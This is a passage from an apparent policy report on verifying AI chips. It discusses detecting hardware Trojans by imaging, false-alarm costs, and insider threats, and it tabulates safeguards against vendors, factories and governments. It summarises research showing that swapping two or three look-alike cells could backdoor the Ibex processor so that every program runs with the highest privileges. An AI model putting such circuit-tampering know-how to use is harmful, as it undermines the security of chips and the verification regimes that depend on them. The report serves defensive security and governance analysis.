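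That false-alarm rate is only about 0.03%, but AI chips have a huge number of cells. At the same rate, a hypothetical chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take one person nearly three working years. A root of trust with a million cells would produce about 330, which the same person could check in a day. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on small, critical parts of the chip.

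The researchers hoped cleaner images would solve the problem at 28 nanometres. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found that this was only partly true. They compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright spots, and averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove dirt and blur. Their method caught every change in the original test, but it raised more false alarms at 65 nanometres.

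But the original test hadn't included the hardest substitutions. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions but the same pattern of vias: five pairs at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. At 65 nanometres, some pairs were nearly identical. Many of these pairs have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes on a 1 as a 1, and an inverter, which turns it into a 0.

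To show the danger, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre design, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. This could let ordinary programs read secret keys or bypass start-up checks. They tested the design only in simulation.

Designers can fix this by avoiding the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. Doing so increased the test design's area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its timing by 0.047%. A factory could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but the inserted cell would no longer look like the one it replaced.

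Neither study tested anything close to a current AI chip. TSMC makes the H100 with technology it markets as a 4-nanometre process, several generations after 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as features shrink. The evidence for a steady trend is thin, because average similarity was almost the same in the three older generations (0.35 to 0.37, where 1 means identical) and then jumped to 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Still, a method that struggles at 28 nanometres may not work at 4.

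This gives treaty partners another reason to prefer separate devices. A simple processor that only signs messages could use older technology and avoid the risky cells, which would make it much easier to inspect than a GPU. A tap that must handle 100 gigabytes per second may need newer technology and lose that advantage.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only samples. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by imaging each layer on a different copy of the chip. For a chip with 100 layers, one complete examination would destroy 100 GPUs, worth $3 million to $4 million in total at the prices assumed earlier.

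Sources disagree about how easily a factory employee could make such a change. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval, which means many people would know about it. Dorschel and colleagues think that one person with access to the files could do it. Both could be right if the person altered the files before the normal approvals began. The cheapest precaution is therefore to sign the design files and record every change before production.

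Comparing a chip with its design can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the design. An inspector has to examine the design itself, and *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) describes that work as still dependent on labour-intensive methods. AI tools may make it faster, but the inspector needs access to the design, which vendors rarely give.

### Which adversaries remain

No single measure deals with every adversary, and the right to delay updates makes one of them more dangerous:

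| Measure | Soonest use | Weakens | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier | Existing chips | A vendor that misreports results | The vendor's keys and firmware; the new operator |
| Public firmware log | Existing chips | A vendor or government that targets one customer with a secret version | Functions hidden in everyone's version |
| Right to delay updates | Existing chips, if verifiers agree | A government that wants a sudden change | The chip's original design; an owner who exploits old flaws |
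| Source inspection and a traffic cap | Existing chips | A vendor that collects too much data | Small leaks; data sent by other routes |
| Open root of trust | New chips | A vendor that hides flaws in that part | The factory; the rest of the chip |
| Split signing key | New chips, for full benefit | A lone insider, thief or government | Two holders who collude |
| Separate device in a sealed enclosure | After more research | The AI chip's vendor and its government | The device's makers; an owner who defeats the seal |
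| Imaging of sampled chips | Older technology now; unproven on AI chips | A factory that alters the circuit | Backdoors in the design; chips outside the sample |

The Malaysian company would benefit from the measures for existing chips even if the vendor never changes its hardware. A firmware log, a 60-day delay and a laboratory that reads the releases would make a secret order to the vendor much harder to carry out. BIS would gain more from running its own verifier. Treaty partners need most of the measures in the table, including those that aren't ready.

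Even if every measure worked as intended, a relying party would still have to assume that:

- the list of chips is complete, because none of these measures can find a chip that nobody recorded;
- the people who inspect code, seals and circuits are competent, and nobody has bribed or threatened enough of them to matter;
- the parties that are supposed to be independent really are;
- everyone who read the published designs didn't miss the same flaw;
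- the chips that inspectors didn't examine are like the ones they did.
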